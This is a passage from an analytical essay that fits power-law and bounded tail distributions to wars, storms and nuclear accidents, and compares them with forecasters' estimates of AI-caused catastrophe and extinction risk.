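- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−w/σ), an exponential curve.
- If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at w = −σ/ξ, so there is a largest possible event.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies the choice of the generalized Pareto family. For a large class of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold resembles some member of this family, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

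The chance of extinction depends heavily on the shape, ξ. If the threshold and the scale are both 1 percent of humanity, a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone when ξ = 1, and a chance of less than one in 10^39 when ξ = 0. When ξ = −0.1, no disaster can kill more than 11 percent.

In a worked example published by Open Philanthropy in 2015, David Roodman estimated the chance of another solar storm like the Carrington event of 1859. His data began in 1957, and the strongest storm in them measured 589 nanotesla. Researchers put the Carrington event at about 850. A power law gave a 17.6 percent chance per decade of a storm that strong. The generalised Pareto curve fitted the largest storms better and gave 0.33 percent. The estimates differ by a factor of 53, even though the Carrington event was only 1.4 times as strong as the largest storm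 in the data.

The thinner curve also had problems. Roodman (2017), in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*, tested his methods on millions of artificial data sets and found that most of the methods gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. He raised his estimate to 0.70 percent and widened the interval from 0–4 percent to 0–11.6 percent. The data favoured a thin tail, but with so few large storms on record, they were also consistent with a much higher risk.

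### A curve that ends at the whole population

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, developed a four-step method that accounts for the limit on deaths while keeping the heavy tail. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. An ordinary fit to these data gave a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite, which is impossible.

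1. They scale each death toll to the world population of 2015, 7.2 billion.
2. They convert each scaled toll y into a new number, z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L)), where L is the smallest toll they count and H is the world population.
3. They fit a generalised Pareto curve to the values of z, which have no upper limit.
4. They convert the fitted curve back into deaths.

L is tiny compared with H, so for a loss of a share x of humanity, the conversion is roughly z = −ln(1 − x). A loss of 1 percent becomes 1.005 percent and a loss of 10 percent becomes 10.5 percent, so the conversion barely changes the death tolls of the wars on record. But a loss of 90 percent becomes 230 percent, and a loss of 100 percent, which is extinction, becomes infinite.

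The fitted shape of 1.59 corresponds to a tail index of 0.63, close to the corrected index of 0.60 for battle deaths. Cirillo and Taleb wanted the curve mainly for estimating averages. They estimated the true mean at 36.9 million deaths for conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after scaling, about twice the mean of the recorded conflicts. Cirillo later wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that the infinite mean is only apparent, and that methods like this one help avoid naive extrapolation.

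Their curve implies a chance of extinction, though they did not estimate it. If extinction means fewer than one survivor out of 7.2 billion, its z is 22.7, about 215 times the z of a 10 percent loss. An event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity therefore has a 215^(−0.63), or 3.4 percent, chance of killing everyone. An ordinary power law with the same index gives 23 percent, so the limit on deaths makes extinction about seven times less likely.

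Other ways of imposing the limit give very different results. One could cut the power law off at the whole population and rescale what is left. A disaster that had killed a tenth of humanity would then have a 0.2 percent chance of killing at least 99 percent, compared with 9 percent on Cirillo and Taleb's curve. There is no data on how the curve behaves near the limit. The deadliest conflict in their catalogue, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed an estimated 19 percent of humanity.

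### Grilo's fits to wars and conflicts

In 2023 Grilo tried many curves instead of choosing one. He took the number of combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014, divided it by the world population, and kept the worst tenth of the years, about 20. He then fitted 111 types of distribution to those years. Assuming that civilians made up half of all war deaths, he used each distribution to calculate the chance that war would kill everyone in a given year.

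The median of the 100 best fits was 6.36 × 10^(−14), or about one in 16 trillion per year. The power law gave 0.0122 percent per year, almost the same as the rate implied by Clare's estimate of about 1 percent before 2100. The generalised Pareto curve gave exactly zero, because its best fit ended before it reached the whole population.

Nearly all the distributions matched the data about equally well by Grilo's measure, R², the share of variation that a curve explains. But their estimates of the annual chance of extinction ranged from zero to 2.95 percent. Clauset, who commented on a draft, said a high R² doesn't show that a heavy-tailed curve fits well. He recommended first testing which distributions are statistically plausible, then combining only those.

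Clauset also warned against reading much into the steep drop at the end of the data. The few largest events vary the most by chance, so a sample from a true power law will often seem to bend downwards. The theorem behind the generalised Pareto family holds exactly only in the limit, and Clauset said nobody can tell how close the record of wars comes to that limit. Grilo replied that similar doubts apply to the power law, which also allows impossible death tolls.

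Clare questioned whether wars since 1816 belong on one curve. He thinks the Second World War was so large partly because globalisation and new weapons had made larger wars possible, and that the range of possible wars has shifted again since then. Grilo answered that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89 percent since its peak in 1962, and that war deaths as a share of humanity show no clear trend over six centuries.

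Grilo's next study, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), used a longer record, from 1400 to 2000, that includes civilian deaths. He fitted power laws to the two deadliest years, then the three deadliest, and so on up to all 601. The estimated risk fell as he concentrated on the most extreme years:

| Years included in the fit | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Deadliest 48 percent (at least 0.034 percent of humanity killed) | about 0.012 percent |
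| Years with at least about 0.1 percent killed | about 0.001 percent |
| Deadliest 33 years | 1.72 × 10^(−10) |
| Deadliest 32 years | 8.98 × 10^(−12) |

He trusts the most extreme years more, because extinction is further out in the same direction, and he considers 32 years a large enough sample. But dropping just the 33rd year lowers the estimate by a factor of 19.

The sample may also contain far fewer than 32 independent observations. Grilo scaled up the early deaths with the same correction that he used for epidemics. The percentages for this correction came from Peter Brecke, who compiled the conflict data and called his figures "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction moves the deadliest years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), so most of the 32 years may come from that one war. Clare had already made a related objection to the earlier study,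 that years of the same war are not separate draws from a distribution.

The generalised Pareto curve had the fatter tail when Grilo used the fitting software on the longer record. It gave a 0.035 percent annual chance of extinction, while the power law gave practically zero. He thought the generalised Pareto curve fitted this record much worse by eye, although its R² was slightly higher.

### What a thinner tail does to the argument about AI

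Grilo's studies use data on small events to estimate the chance of extinction, while his argument against Dickens assumes a chance of extinction and estimates smaller disasters from it. A thinner tail therefore lowers the extinction estimate in the studies but, as with the exponential curve earlier, raises the estimated number of smaller disasters in the argument against Dickens.

The table's third column is based on Steinhardt's estimate that a 10 percent loss from any cause happens once every 500 years. The last column is calculated from Dickens's 6 percent chance of extinction in ten years, using the Poisson formula.

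| Curve | Chance that a 10 percent loss becomes extinction | Extinctions per year, from Steinhardt's rate | Chance of a 10 percent loss in ten years, from Dickens's 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, index 0.63 | 23 percent | 1 in 2,100 | 23 percent |
| Cirillo and Taleb's bounded curve | 3.4 percent | 1 in 15,000 | 84 percent |
| Grilo's medians, wars 1816–2014 | 0.0002 percent | 1 in 270 million | practically certain |

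The last row is rough because it divides Grilo's median for extinction by his median for a 10 percent loss, and the two medians may come from different distributions. Taken literally, it would mean that Dickens should expect about 34,000 disasters in ten years that each kill at least 10 percent of humanity.

Nobody believes that, so nobody can consistently get a 6 percent chance of extinction from such a curve. Grilo would conclude that the 6 percent is far too high. Dickens would conclude that nearly all of it comes from something that is not on the curve, as he had said of superintelligent AI. As the curve gets thinner, its exact index matters less, and it becomes clearer that the two men disagree about whether AI belongs on it.

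Grilo doesn't apply his war estimate to AI as a whole. He agreed that an annual chance of extinction from AI as low as 6 × 10^(−14) would not make sense. He thinks advanced AI is more like a new species than a war, but that past deaths are good evidence about wars and terrorist attacks that use AI.

### When the largest events have their own cause

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings, are even more common than a power law predicts. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette 2009) defines them as events that are "statistically and mechanistically different from the rest of their smaller siblings". On the usual view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that kept growing, whereas a dragon king involves some process that the smaller events lack.

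One of his examples is a material under constant stress. Many small cracks form, releasing energies that follow a power law, and then the material breaks apart in a rupture that releases many times more energy than any earlier crack. Another example is the stock market. If a 10 percent fall in one day happens about once in four years, and each day is independent, three such falls in a row should happen about once in 4 million years. Crashes that large have happened several times in recent decades, because during a crash one loss helps to cause the next.

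Nuclear accidents are a closer example for which there are measurements. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared accidents by the radiation they released, on a scale where each step of 1 means ten times as much. Smaller releases followed a power law over a thousandfold range. But four accidents (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym) scored between 7 and 8, and none of the others scored above 5. If the curve for the smaller releases had held for larger ones, about one of the 15 accidents in the sample would have scored 7 or more. A model with a separate group for the largest accidents fitted significantly better (p = 0.04).

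They suggest this happens because, beyond some threshold, one failure sets off others until nobody can control the accident. The evidence is weaker for financial damage, where the three costliest accidents stood out less clearly and the largest ones still followed a roughly straight line. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concluded more confidently, from both measures, that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings.

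Wheatley and colleagues also found that the damage curve changed shape after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier, with an index of about 0.55. They suggest that better safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. A curve fitted before 1980 would have badly underestimated Chernobyl and Fukushima.

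An all-or-nothing AI disaster would be a dragon king in Sornette's sense, because it would have a cause that smaller disasters lack and would be far more likely than their curve suggests. The cause would be an AI that nobody could stop, whereas the smaller accidents and attacks involve weaker systems. With an index of 0.60, Dickens's one in a thousand chance of a 10 percent loss with survivors would imply about a 0.03 percent chance of extinction, not 6 percent.

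The nuclear researchers had four accidents to examine, whereas Dickens has only an argument about how a superintelligent AI would behave. Even with data, dragon kings are hard to establish. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, see clear evidence for them in many systems but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. *Black swans, power laws, and dragon-kings*, a 2012 review, treats it as an open question whether power laws can be extended to extreme natural disasters such as earthquakes and floods.

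Grilo answers that the unobserved part of the curve could just as well be steeper than a power law as flatter, so *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* treats the power law as a reasonable middle course. He had seen both patterns in the war data, where the curve was flatter than a power law between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of humanity killed in a year, as if it contained a dragon king, and dropped steeply above that.

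This answer would be good if nobody knew anything about what causes the largest events. But the disagreement about AI is over a specific cause, and the shape of the war curve is weak evidence about whether that cause exists. Equal uncertainty in both directions also doesn't cancel out, because the high possibility adds much more to the average than the low one takes away. Suppose a power law gives a risk of 0.01 percent, and the true risk is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average is then about 0.05 percent, five times the power law's figure.

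### Averaging curves that disagree

This problem was central to Grilo and Greenblatt's dispute over the 2023 war study. Grilo had summarised his 100 best fits by their median, 6.36 × 10^(−14) a year, but their mean is 0.132 percent a year, about 20 billion times higher.

Greenblatt thought that something close to the mean was right. If ten models of the tail seem equally plausible, and the data hardly help to choose between them, each should get about a tenth of the weight. The overall probability is then the average of their predictions:

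P(extinction) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is the probability that a model is correct and each p is the chance of extinction if it is. The highest predictions dominate the sum. Greenblatt saw this as an advantage, because the risk of extreme events really does come mostly from the possibility that the tail is heavy.

Grilo objected that the mean does not reflect very low predictions. His 33 best fits averaged about 10^(−13). Adding the 34th, which gave 0.0219 percent, raised the mean to 6 in a million. He didn't think one more curve should increase the estimate more than ten-million-fold. He also noted that medians have done better than means on Metaculus questions, and that a leading group of forecasters drops the highest and lowest predictions before averaging.

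The formula supports Greenblatt, since it follows from the rules of probability when exactly one of the models is correct. A forecaster would have to give the power law a weight of at most one in 2 billion to get an answer as low as Grilo's median. Clauset's tests could not rule out a power law for large wars, so it is hard to justify such confidence that the power law is wrong. Giving it a weight of even 1 percent makes the annual risk at least one in a million.

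But equal weights are hard to justify too. The 111 distributions are the ones that a software library happens to include. One fit gives a 2.95 percent chance of extinction every year, which would have left humanity with a 0.3 percent chance of surviving from 1816 to 2014. Survival alone is weak evidence against that fit, because nobody would be around to record an extinction, but such a curve would also predict wars that killed most of humanity, and there haven't been any. Fits like this help make the mean 11 times the power law's estimate. Grilo accepted that a weighted mean could be reasonable if extreme predictions got less weight, so the dispute is about how small those weights should be.

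Greenblatt also argued that applying the method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years would make an impact that kills a billion people look astronomically unlikely. He concluded that either people often have good reason to move very far from such estimates, or the estimates are poor starting points. Grilo replied that the asteroid data are much further from extinction. War killed 0.3 percent of humanity in the worst year, so deaths would have to be about 300 times higher to kill everyone, whereas asteroid deaths would have to be at least ten million times higher. He added that a physical model also puts the annual chance of extinction from asteroids and comets at about 2 × 10^(−14), though Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, not extinction.

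Clare agreed that his own estimate of about 1 percent before 2100 was probably too high, but he distrusted Grilo's tiny probability because it implies an extinction-level war about once every 15 trillion years. Raising that to even a 0.001 percent annual risk would require evidence that favoured the higher risk by about 160 million to one. Clare thought nuclear arsenals, biological weapons research and autonomous weapons made such a low starting point unreasonable. Grilo replied that human intuition is bad at judging very small probabilities. He also said his figure was a starting point based on history, not his final estimate, and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

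In all of Grilo's fitted curves where the annual risk of extinction from war was 0.0122 percent or more, the chance of extinction in a year when war killed a tenth of humanity was at least 14.8 percent. Grilo considered that chance extremely high. Clare found it high but "not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own original estimate might be ten times too large. Grilo replied that the correction could be much bigger, because a curve where that chance was 1.44 percent gave an annual risk about 360 times lower.

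The 14.8 percent corresponds to a tail index of 0.83, slightly above every index from whole wars in the previous section. Those studies therefore all imply a higher conditional chance if their power laws continue to extinction. Anyone who shares Grilo's reaction has a reason to doubt that the power laws continue that far.

### A little confidence in a dangerous model

Grilo also estimated a 0.004 percent chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100, by fitting a power law to forecasts of smaller AI disasters. The argument over averages explains why this estimate did not much trouble Dickens. His point about someone who is 99 percent confident in a power law was a reply to it.

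With the other 1 percent on a model that gives extinction a 6 percent chance, the overall risk is

0.99 × 0.004 percent + 0.01 × 6 percent = 0.064 percent

and the second model supplies 94 percent of the total. The two figures cover different periods, since 0.004 percent runs to 2100 and 6 percent covers only ten years. Correcting for this makes the point stronger. If Grilo's risk is spread evenly over about 76 years, his model contributes only 0.0005 percent in a decade, and the second model supplies 99 percent of the total. It would still supply half if it had just a one in 11,000 chance of being correct.

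Grilo has answered such arguments by saying that a model's weight should depend on what it predicts, so a model that gives a high chance of extinction should start with less weight because it conflicts with the historical record. He also cites Karnofsky, who argues that an estimate with little evidence behind it deserves less trust the more extreme it is.

This is a fair objection to inventing a frightening model and automatically giving it a 1 percent chance of being right. But to keep his overall chance of extinction for the decade below one in a million, Grilo can give any model that puts the risk at 6 percent at most a one in 60,000 chance. Records of past wars can't support that much confidence about superintelligent AI, especially since Grilo thinks they are the wrong comparison.

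### Clauset's verdict

Clauset, who has studied heavy-tailed data for about 20 years, was the bluntest about Grilo's war estimates. "These calculations are fun, but they are not science," he wrote. He thought they might be useful as statistical thought experiments and help people think about the causes of war, but that nobody should believe the numbers are accurate so far beyond the data.

Grilo responded that Clauset had also extrapolated a long way, in a *Science Advances* paper where he forecast when a war might cause a billion battle deaths. A billion is about 60 times the number of battle deaths in the Second World War, and extinction would be about 480 times that number. Clauset did not estimate the probability of extinction in that paper.

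A 2026 article on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a similar conclusion from data on floods, wildfires, earthquakes, rainfall and other hazards. Many follow a power law closely over part of their range and then depart from it. The sizes of rain clusters, for example, appear to follow a power law perfectly across a thousandfold range, but larger clusters don't fit. The article also extended the curve for terrorist attacks to the whole population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years. It gave this result little weight because the calculation goes more than a millionfold beyond the deadliest attack on record. It recommended using power laws for events of roughly the sizes already observed, and called their use much further out "questionable at best".

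## What forecasters' own numbers imply

One can ask people for the probabilities of losing 10 percent of humanity and of human extinction, then calculate the index that connects them, instead of extending a curve past the data. Few surveys ask for both. The largest that did was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate.

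### The 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. From June to October they made individual forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Because the outcomes would not be known until 2100, they also used "reciprocal scoring", which gave the highest scores to participants who best predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers.

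A catastrophe had to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. On a power law, the difference between 5,000 survivors and none is too small to matter, so the implied index is still the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Hadshar and the institute report these median forecasts for AI:

| Group and date | 10 percent loss | Extinction | Implied index |
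|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01 percent | 0.0001 percent | 2.00 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73 percent | 0.03 percent | 1.39 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13 percent | 0.38 percent | 0.75 |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35 percent | 0.02 percent | 1.24 |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.66 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12 percent | 3 percent | 0.60 |

For the period to 2100, the experts' medians imply that an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, and the superforecasters' medians imply an 18 percent chance. Both groups therefore expect most such disasters to leave survivors, whereas Dickens's index of 0.007 implies that almost none would.

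The index falls as the period gets longer. One explanation is that forecasters expect early AI disasters to come from weak systems that couldn't kill everyone, and later ones to come from much stronger systems. If we subtract the 2050 figures from the 2100 figures, the second half of the century has an index of about 0.60 for the superforecasters and 0.57 for the experts. But the superforecasters' index for nuclear war also falls, from 2.70 by 2030 to 1.73 by 2100, and this explanation doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. Some of the drop for AI may therefore reflect how people handle very small probabilities.

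The superforecasters' medians for other risks by 2100 show how unusual AI is:

| Cause | 10 percent loss | Extinction | Conditional extinction chance | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 percent | 0.38 percent | 18 percent | 0.75 |
| Natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids | 0.05 percent | 0.0043 percent | 8.6 percent | 1.07 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 percent | 0.074 percent | 1.9 percent | 1.73 |
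| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 percent | 0.01 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.90 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 percent | 0.0018 percent | 0.2 percent | 2.74 |

The institute asked about the two kinds of pathogen only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Even so, the gap is large. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The experts' forecasts show the same pattern less strongly. Thirteen nuclear experts gave a median chance of 8 percent that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity and 0.55 percent that it would kill everyone, which implies an index of 1.16. The AI experts' forecasts for AI imply an index of 0.60.

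The index of 1.73 for nuclear war is also more than twice any index fitted to whole wars. Superforecasters seem to share Grilo's view that the real curve for wars drops faster than a power law near extinction. They don't seem to apply this view to AI, where their index is close to the ones fitted to wars.

A mixed distribution can produce the same two numbers, so that closeness doesn't show that the forecasters had a power law in mind. Suppose that partial AI disasters followed a power law with the superforecasters' nuclear index of 1.73, and that extinction had an additional lump of probability. Matching their AI forecasts would require a 1.78 percent chance of a 10 percent loss from the power law and a 0.35 percent chance of extinction from the lump. The lump would account for about 91 percent of their total chance of extinction. The same calculation with the experts' figures and the nuclear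 experts' index gives 78 percent.

### Metaculus and the 95 percent threshold

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) also covers both severities, but its upper threshold is lower. A catastrophe must reduce the population by at least 10 percent within five years, and near extinction means a fall of at least 95 percent within 25 years. Under a power law,

S(0.95) / S(0.1) = (0.95 / 0.1)^(−k) = 9.5^(−k)

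If P is the chance that a catastrophe becomes a near extinction, then

k = log10(1/P) / log10(9.5)

In mid-2026, 329 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people. The implied index is 0.523/0.978, or 0.53. The correction, dividing by 0.978 instead of 1, raises the index by only about 2 percent.

The chance is much lower for other causes. Metaculus forecasters put it at 7 percent for a biological catastrophe, which implies an index of 1.18, and 5 percent for a nuclear one, which implies an index of 1.33. AI stands out more for its severity than its frequency. If a global catastrophe happens, forecasters give AI a 25 percent chance of being the cause, while Metaculus forecasters give nuclear war 22 percent and biotechnology 22.8 percent.

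Older forecasts implied that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, was even more likely to kill nearly everyone. Tamay (2021), who wrote the questions, later updated his post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* with forecasts from September 2023 that gave more weight to people with better track records. These gave a 6.16 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39 percent chance of near extinction from AI, which implies an index of 0.27. The ordinary community forecast, which includes all forecasters, once gave a 50 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people, compared with 30 percent in 2026.

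The Ragnarök question about AI is more useful here than the tournament because each forecaster answers the conditional question directly, so each answer implies that person's own index. When the community forecast was 50 percent, the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 87.5 percent, which correspond to indices of 0.84 and 0.06. Some forecasters' indices were thus higher than those for most wars and others were close to Dickens's, so the median described neither group well.

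A 95 percent loss may also be much easier to cause than extinction. Under a power law with an index of 0.53, a disaster that kills at least 95 percent of people has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Metaculus forecasters seem to think that chance is much lower. At one point their answers implied a 3.5 percent chance of losing at least 95 percent of humanity by 2100 from all causes, but only a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, which means a loss that large would have a one in seven chance of being total. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two sets of questions. Still, several tournament teams made a similar point, that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

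### Newer forecasts

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their numbers are best read as a record of what they thought in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

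The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel in May and June about AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Date | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| By 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| By 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

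In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary doesn't include a forecast of extinction, so we can't calculate a power-law index from it. If the AI experts' ratio from 2022 still held, a forecast of 10 percent would correspond to a 2.5 percent chance of extinction. But the ratio might be different in a world with such capable AI, and Dickens and Grilo disagree about whether it would be.

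In another study with the same limitation, experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026). But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, so these estimates can't be placed on a curve of deaths.

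### Grilo's extrapolation from small AI disasters

Grilo extrapolates in the opposite direction, from Metaculus forecasts of small AI disasters up to extinction, and gets a 0.004 percent chance of extinction by 2100. His comment to Dickens doesn't name the questions or give the index he fitted, so readers can only reconstruct his calculation approximately.

Two Metaculus questions are of the right kind. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its forecasters gave an 80 percent chance. A companion question, with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, was at 25 percent. Counting only the death thresholds, the extrapolation goes as follows:

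1. The Poisson formula turns the two probabilities into expected numbers of 1.61 and 0.29 events.
2. The expected number falls by a factor of 5.6 when the death toll rises tenfold, so k is log10(5.6), or 0.75.
3. Extinction would be 8 million times as deadly as a disaster that killed 1,000 people. Its expected number is therefore 0.29 × 8,000,000^(−0.75), or about 2 in a million.
4. If that covers seven years and the rate stays the same for the 75 years up to 2100, the total is about 0.002 percent.

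This is half of Grilo's figure, which suggests that he may have done something similar, although the match could be a coincidence. The result also depends heavily on which threshold forecasters had in mind. The death threshold rises tenfold between the two questions, but the damage threshold rises 200-fold. If forecasters were mostly thinking about damage, the step is 200-fold and the index drops to about 0.32. Extending that curve from 1,000 deaths gives nearly a 2 percent chance of extinction, about 800 times the chance implied by the tenfold step.

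Direct forecasts are also far above 0.004 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is 95 times as high, and the AI experts' 3 percent is 750 times as high. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes to AI roughly 3 percentage points of Metaculus's forecast for extinction or near extinction, which is about the same as the experts' figure. Grilo's figure covers only malfunctions, which explains some of the gap. But to explain the whole gap, misuse would have to account for more than 98 percent of the superforecasters' extinction risk.

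Most of the gap between the reconstructed curve and the forecasts appears at death tolls well below extinction. The curve gives about a 0.012 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) gives a 35 percent chance of such a fall from any cause, and attributing a quarter of that to AI gives 8.75 percent. For a power law to match both this figure and the Metaculus forecast for 1,000 deaths, its index would have to be about 0.26.

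The 2026 panel's answers show a similar pattern. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If we treat that event as a disaster with 50 deaths, the index between it and a 10 percent loss is 0.28 with slow progress and 0.18 with rapid progress. Forecasters thus give enormous AI disasters a much higher probability than a curve through their forecasts of small ones would predict.

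Grilo can reply that his method is meant to avoid this mistake. Questions about small disasters resolve within a few years, so forecasters can learn from their errors, while nobody has practice forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity. But the method assumes that AI in 2090 will be no more dangerous than AI in 2030, and that the largest disasters would have the same causes as the small ones. Dickens rejects both assumptions, and forecasts of small malfunctions can't test either one.

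### How far to trust the implied indices

The median answers to two questions can come from different people. Suppose one expert gives a 3 percent chance of losing 10 percent of humanity and the same chance of extinction, a second gives 12 and 0.12 percent, and a third gives 50 and 5 percent. Their indices are 0, 2 and 1. The medians are 12 and 3 percent, the same as the AI experts' medians in the tournament, and they imply an index of 0.60, which matches none of the three. Many of the real experts could similarly think that AI would kill either everyone or no one.

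The individual answers varied widely. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 7 of the tournament's 163 forecasts of AI extinction were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. A forecaster who gives extinction no chance but gives a 10 percent loss some chance has an infinite index. Grilo called the zeros unreasonable, though he supposed the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. Without the zeros, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was equivalent to about one in a million to 37 percent by 2100. His own estimate of 0.004 percent is low but within that range.

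Results also depend on which participants one trusts. Among the fifth of participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted what others would say, the implied index for AI by 2100 was 1.32 for superforecasters and 1.10 for experts, roughly twice the figures for all superforecasters and all experts. People who predict others' answers well are not necessarily right about AI, and the top group of experts had only five members. The full group of experts may not be typical either, since about 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

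The wording of the question can matter even more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who have more experience with probabilities. If people who answer in percentages avoid very small numbers, they will overstate the chance of extinction more than the chance of a 10 percent loss, and the implied index will be too low. In the institute's public survey, the median chance that nuclear war would kill 10 percent of humanity by 2100 was 10 percent, and the median chance that it would cause extinction was 2 percent. Those medians imply an index of 0.70, compared with 1.73 for the superforecasters.

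Incentives have the opposite effect. A market can still pay most people who correctly bet on a 10 percent loss, but not those who correctly bet on extinction, so extinction forecasts are too low and the implied index is too high. Yudkowsky tried to get around this problem on Manifold with a question that closes before its outcome is known, so that traders can profit from changes in the price. Its price implied a 13 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, compared with 5 percent in a similar ordinary market. However, people who share Yudkowsky's views may have been more likely to find his market.

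Metaculus awards points instead of money, and one user half-jokingly recommended always giving extinction the lowest possible probability. A commenter on Tamay's post thought the points gave forecasters little incentive to do this on questions about 2100. He estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a forecaster would be alive, still care about the points and be able to collect them. He was more worried about questions with nearer deadlines.

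Small markets can also produce probabilities that contradict each other. At one point Manifold gave a 55 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56 percent chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

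Some critics reject such estimates altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts and estimates of the risk of dying in a plane crash draw on long records, she argues, but there is no record of AI causing extinction. In her view, averaging many experts' answers only combines baseless numbers into one. She cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, which argues that past events such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are too unlike extinction caused by AI to serve as a guide.

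Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, had already defended such forecasts in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said people will keep discussing these risks anyway, and tracking forecasts over time shows how beliefs change and what people expect different policies to achieve. He also admitted that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low, so he agrees with much of Shendruk's point. His defence is a good reason to collect the forecasts, but not to believe that an index of 0.60 describes real AI disasters.

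An implied index may still be somewhat more reliable than the probabilities behind it. If a forecaster overestimates the chance of dangerous AI arriving this century by a factor of three, both probabilities will be about three times too high, and the error cancels out of the ratio that determines the index. In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for a 10 percent loss and 7.9 times for extinction, but the two implied indices differed by only 0.15. Errors that affect only one of the probabilities, such as underestimating how hard it is to kill the last few million people, don't cancel.

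Shendruk's criticism also matters less for Grilo's original objection to Dickens, because two hunches can contradict each other even if neither is based on data.

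## What smaller AI disasters, or their absence, would show

If the chance of extinction over ten years is 6 percent, a power law predicts many smaller AI disasters, while an all-or-nothing distribution predicts almost none. People would still be alive to count smaller disasters, so the count can help them choose between the two distributions.

### How many smaller disasters to expect

The 6 percent corresponds to 0.062 expected extinctions, so under a power law the expected number of events in ten years that kill at least a fraction x of humanity is

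N(x) = 0.062 · x^(−k)

With an index of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.1 percent, x^(−k) is 0.001^(−0.60), or 63, so N is 3.9. The chance that no such event happens is e^(−3.9), or 2 percent. The same steps give the other rows:

| Deaths, at least | Share of humanity | x^(−0.60) | Expected events in ten years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
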